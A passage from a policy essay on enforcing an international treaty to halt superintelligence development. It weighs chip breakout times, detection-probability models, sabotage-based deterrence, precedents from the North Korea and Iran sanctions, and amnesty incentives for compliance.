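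Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. The table therefore uses two targets, a training run the size of the largest existing ones and a run 20 times larger. It assumes that the state has, or had, a million H100-equivalents (about 5% of the stock Epoch AI counted in 2026) and that they run at 40% of their top 8-bit speed.

| What the treaty did with the chips | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁸ FLOP |
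|---|---|---|
| Monitored them while they ran | 1 week | 5 months |
| Switched them off but left them in place | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| Destroyed them but left the chip factories running | 3 months | 15 months |
| Destroyed them and stopped the factories | 6 months | 18 months |

The second row assumes that engineers need a month to restore power and cooling and replace failed parts. The third assumes that the state makes as many chips as Huawei did in late 2025, about 1,450 H100-equivalents a day, and puts each to work at once. One H100 performs 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day at this speed. Since the number of working chips grows steadily from zero, the time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is:

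√(2 × 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1,450 × 6.8 × 10¹⁹)) ≈ 100 days

An idle factory would need roughly another three months to turn blank silicon wafers into finished chips. Scher and colleagues think a country with neither chips nor factories might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure.

Other governments could respond in less than a week only with measures they had prepared in advance, such as chip licences that expire. The draft treaty gives a suspected state five days just to explain itself. Diplomats might arrange sanctions within a month or two if the major powers agreed, but sanctions take much longer to change a state's behaviour. If the violation used monitored chips that were already running, sanctions would almost certainly come too late to stop a training run as large as today's largest.

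Switching off the chips adds about a month to the time available to respond, whatever the size of the run. That is a large increase for a short run but makes little difference for one that lasts five months. Inspectors could make restarting slower by storing some essential parts, such as network switches, in another country. The earlier draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, requires owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing, and has inspectors confirm that they stay off.

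Destroying chips gives the most time to respond to a violation, but only if inspectors also control the chip factories. A million H100s cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices, and destroying them would also end their permitted uses. Scher and colleagues accept that keeping chips makes breakout faster. They chose to keep them so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and the political will to enforce the treaty.

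They also mention ways to make quitting the treaty harder without destroying anything. Each superpower could install a switch in the other's data centres that permanently disables the chips, or the parties could move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate the chips if their owner withdrew. Either measure would shorten the response time to minutes or days. But a third country would need to be strong enough to refuse a superpower that wanted its chips back.

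### A violation by the United States or China

The United States and China must both agree to every council decision, so the council can't punish either country without its consent. The earlier draft proposed a council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and let it decide most matters by majority vote. That council could have ruled against the United States or China, but it couldn't have forced them to obey.

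If the United States violated the treaty, other countries would have some leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could stop supplying it with chipmaking machines, chips and memory, but all three depend on it for their defence. China could restrict exports of rare-earth metals, which many industries need. Even under an embargo, American companies would keep the millions of chips they already own. Assuming that neither side could remotely disable the other's chips, Finke thinks the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

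The most credible penalty may be for the other side to stop complying too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this threat for a pause between two leading AI powers. In its main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by copying. If the leader halts and the follower secretly continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as there is less left to copy. The leader has to detect the violation and resume development within that time.

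This margin shrinks during a pause if both countries keep adding chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that waited a year before cheating would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even if it cheated at the start of the pause.

Gan also calculates how likely detection has to be. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, getting away with cheating is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. If a cheat gets caught in time, the other country resumes development and both end up racing. A country does at least as well by complying as by cheating if:

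2.5 ≥ *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

This holds when *p*, the chance of timely detection, is at least 32%. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep *p* that high, which costs more. With Gan's figures, after about 19 months the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months.

Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates aren't predictions. The more useful finding is that a treaty gets harder to enforce if unused computing power piles up. An essay on a similar agreement, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, compares this build-up to dry tinder. The MIRI draft lets the council limit chip production, and Gan's results are a good reason to do so.

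A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It makes cheating unprofitable in Gan's example, but a state that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Anyone who thinks one successful attempt could end in human extinction would want to prevent attempts, not just make them unprofitable.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that both would move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side could send auditors. If the agreement broke down, each could destroy the other's computing hardware. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point, and asks whether the two countries are supposed to go through regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The MIRI draft's consultations and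 deadlines partly answer this objection, but the veto means they may end without a decision.

Plan A itself gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

### Threatening sabotage and strikes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through it, and that fear of sabotage would hold each side back. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

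The threats would escalate. A state would start by spying on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They don't expect a treaty to hold unless someone is prepared to use force to uphold it.

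*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence needs a clear line, the ability to punish anyone who crosses it, and the will to do so. States also have to know when a rival crosses the line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they can't easily observe one another's progress. A treaty would help make the line clear by setting a compute limit in FLOP, and would help states detect violations by putting monitors at declared sites.

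Few governments would bomb a nuclear power's data centre over a training run just above the draft's cap, even though the draft's presumption that such runs aim at superintelligence would give them a legal argument for doing so. The parties should set a much higher compute limit for military action than for a violation, because nobody would believe a threat to bomb over a small breach, and so it would not deter one.

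The threat also requires that rivals be able to damage an AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on a project and sabotage it. This conflicts with any rule that developers must tightly secure their weights, because the same security would keep out saboteurs.

Escalation is the most serious danger, since both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. A government that saw foreign missiles destroy its data centres couldn't be sure that its command centres weren't next. The draft's promise not to retaliate would mean little at that moment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also raises this risk, and adds that MAIM works only if governments believe that pressing ahead could lead to sabotage or war. But it concedes that an unrestrained AI race also makes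 war more likely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to such criticism by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should concentrate on making the threats stable.

States may also blame the wrong attacker or mistake an accident for an attack. Sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, and a large training run can have several faults a day. A state might retaliate against an innocent rival after a real fault. It might also fail to recognize sabotage, in which case the attack would slow the project without deterring anyone. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that AI may make it impossible to identify attackers with confidence, and that it could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate stages. The paper also raises the question of whether AI companies and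 scientists would become legal targets in wartime.

Dispersed chips would survive many attacks. If a strike destroyed 90% of a state's million chips, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a training run as large as today's largest. Undeclared chips are even harder to destroy, because an attacker doesn't know where they are. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under Plan A. Out of 20 million chips, that would leave 300,000 missing, which could complete such a run in 24 days if someone had gathered them in one place.

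Bombing a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Developers regularly save a partly trained model to recover from faults, and a government that expected an attack would keep copies in several places. It would lose perhaps a few hours of training and could continue wherever it still had chips. Once the model was finished, an attacker might have to destroy nearly every data centre able to run it. Force is therefore much more useful before a run ends than afterwards, which gives governments a reason to strike early, when their evidence is weakest.

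A limited strike might still be justified against a small state with one large site, few spare chips and no nuclear weapons. It could delay the project for months or years, and the attacker could repeat it. Attacking the United States or China would risk nuclear war and might delay the project by only a few weeks.

### What penalties achieved in North Korea and Iran

North Korea quit the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 with one day's notice. It said it had already served the rest of the 90-day notice period in 1993, before it suspended an earlier withdrawal. Finke notes that the United Nations still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The legal dispute made no practical difference. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

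The UN Security Council made its sanctions on North Korea much harsher in 2016 and 2017. The country's exports collapsed, but it kept its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. The penalties made the weapons programme expensive, but they came after North Korea already had the weapons it wanted, and its neighbours cared more about avoiding a war or the collapse of the state than about enforcing the sanctions.

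Sanctions achieved more against Iran, for a time. UN measures and restrictions on Iran's oil sales and banks helped bring it to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor its nuclear sites, and in return other countries lifted many of the sanctions. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

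Sabotage and bombing have had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The attacks did heavy damage, but by November inspectors still hadn't returned to the bombed enrichment sites and couldn't account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Similarly, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 to punish it for obstructing inspections, and inspectors didn't return for four years.

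Destroying a model to enforce an AI treaty would be even harder than destroying Iran's uranium, because a government could copy the model before an attack and send it anywhere.

One mechanism in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked as intended. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China could not block it, but they called it invalid and said they wouldn't recognise it.

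The MIRI draft could address its own veto problem the same way. Once an independent panel had found a violation, penalties such as a chip embargo would begin automatically unless the council agreed to stop them, so the accused state could no longer protect itself by refusing to vote. A thirty-day delay would be too long if that state had a million working chips, so the penalties would have to begin within a few days. Other states might still ignore the penalties, as two major powers announced they would in Iran's case.

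### Reasons to comply

Sanctions on Iran worked best when Iran could expect something in return for conceding. MIRI proposes offering members the use of the coalition's data centres for permitted AI, along with technical help and cost sharing for poorer countries. Providing access over the internet gives the coalition more leverage than shipping chips, because the coalition can cut off access within minutes and the customer has no hardware to misuse. Governments may hesitate to depend on access that can be withdrawn so quickly. The offer would be more attractive under a rule that nobody may cut off a member without a finding against it.

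Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit of joining, but don't say what the coalition would promise. It could promise to defend members against attacks that use AI, or not to strike any site that inspectors had cleared. Governments have reason to doubt such promises. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Libya abandoned its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

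Amnesty is easier to offer and to believe. The earlier treaty draft requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to stop and report it, but doesn't promise leniency for doing so. A minister who finds an illegal project, or a company with smuggled chips, may then decide that it is safer to hide the violation.

A better rule would give full immunity to anyone who declares hidden chips during the treaty's first 120 days, when every state has to register its clusters anyway. After that, penalties could rise with time but stay well below those for violations that inspectors find. To qualify, the violator would have to hand over the chips, the weights and the purchase records, which might expose other buyers. A useful addition would be the rule in American competition law that the first member of a cartel to confess can escape prosecution and the others can't, which gives each a reason to report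 before the rest do. This should work well against networks and groups of companies that cheat together.

South Africa shows that a state can disclose a serious secret without suffering for it. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. In 1993 its president admitted to the program and invited inspectors to check the country's records and sites. They found no sign that it had kept anything back, and other countries treated the disclosure as a success. But South Africa had already decided it no longer needed the weapons.

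A government that still wants superintelligence would be harder to persuade. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher points out that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, including in the country that built it. A leader who believes this gains nothing from cheating, while one who expects to stay in control of a superintelligence will see the treaty as blocking an enormous gain. Research that settles how dangerous such systems would be could therefore improve compliance as much as heavier penalties.
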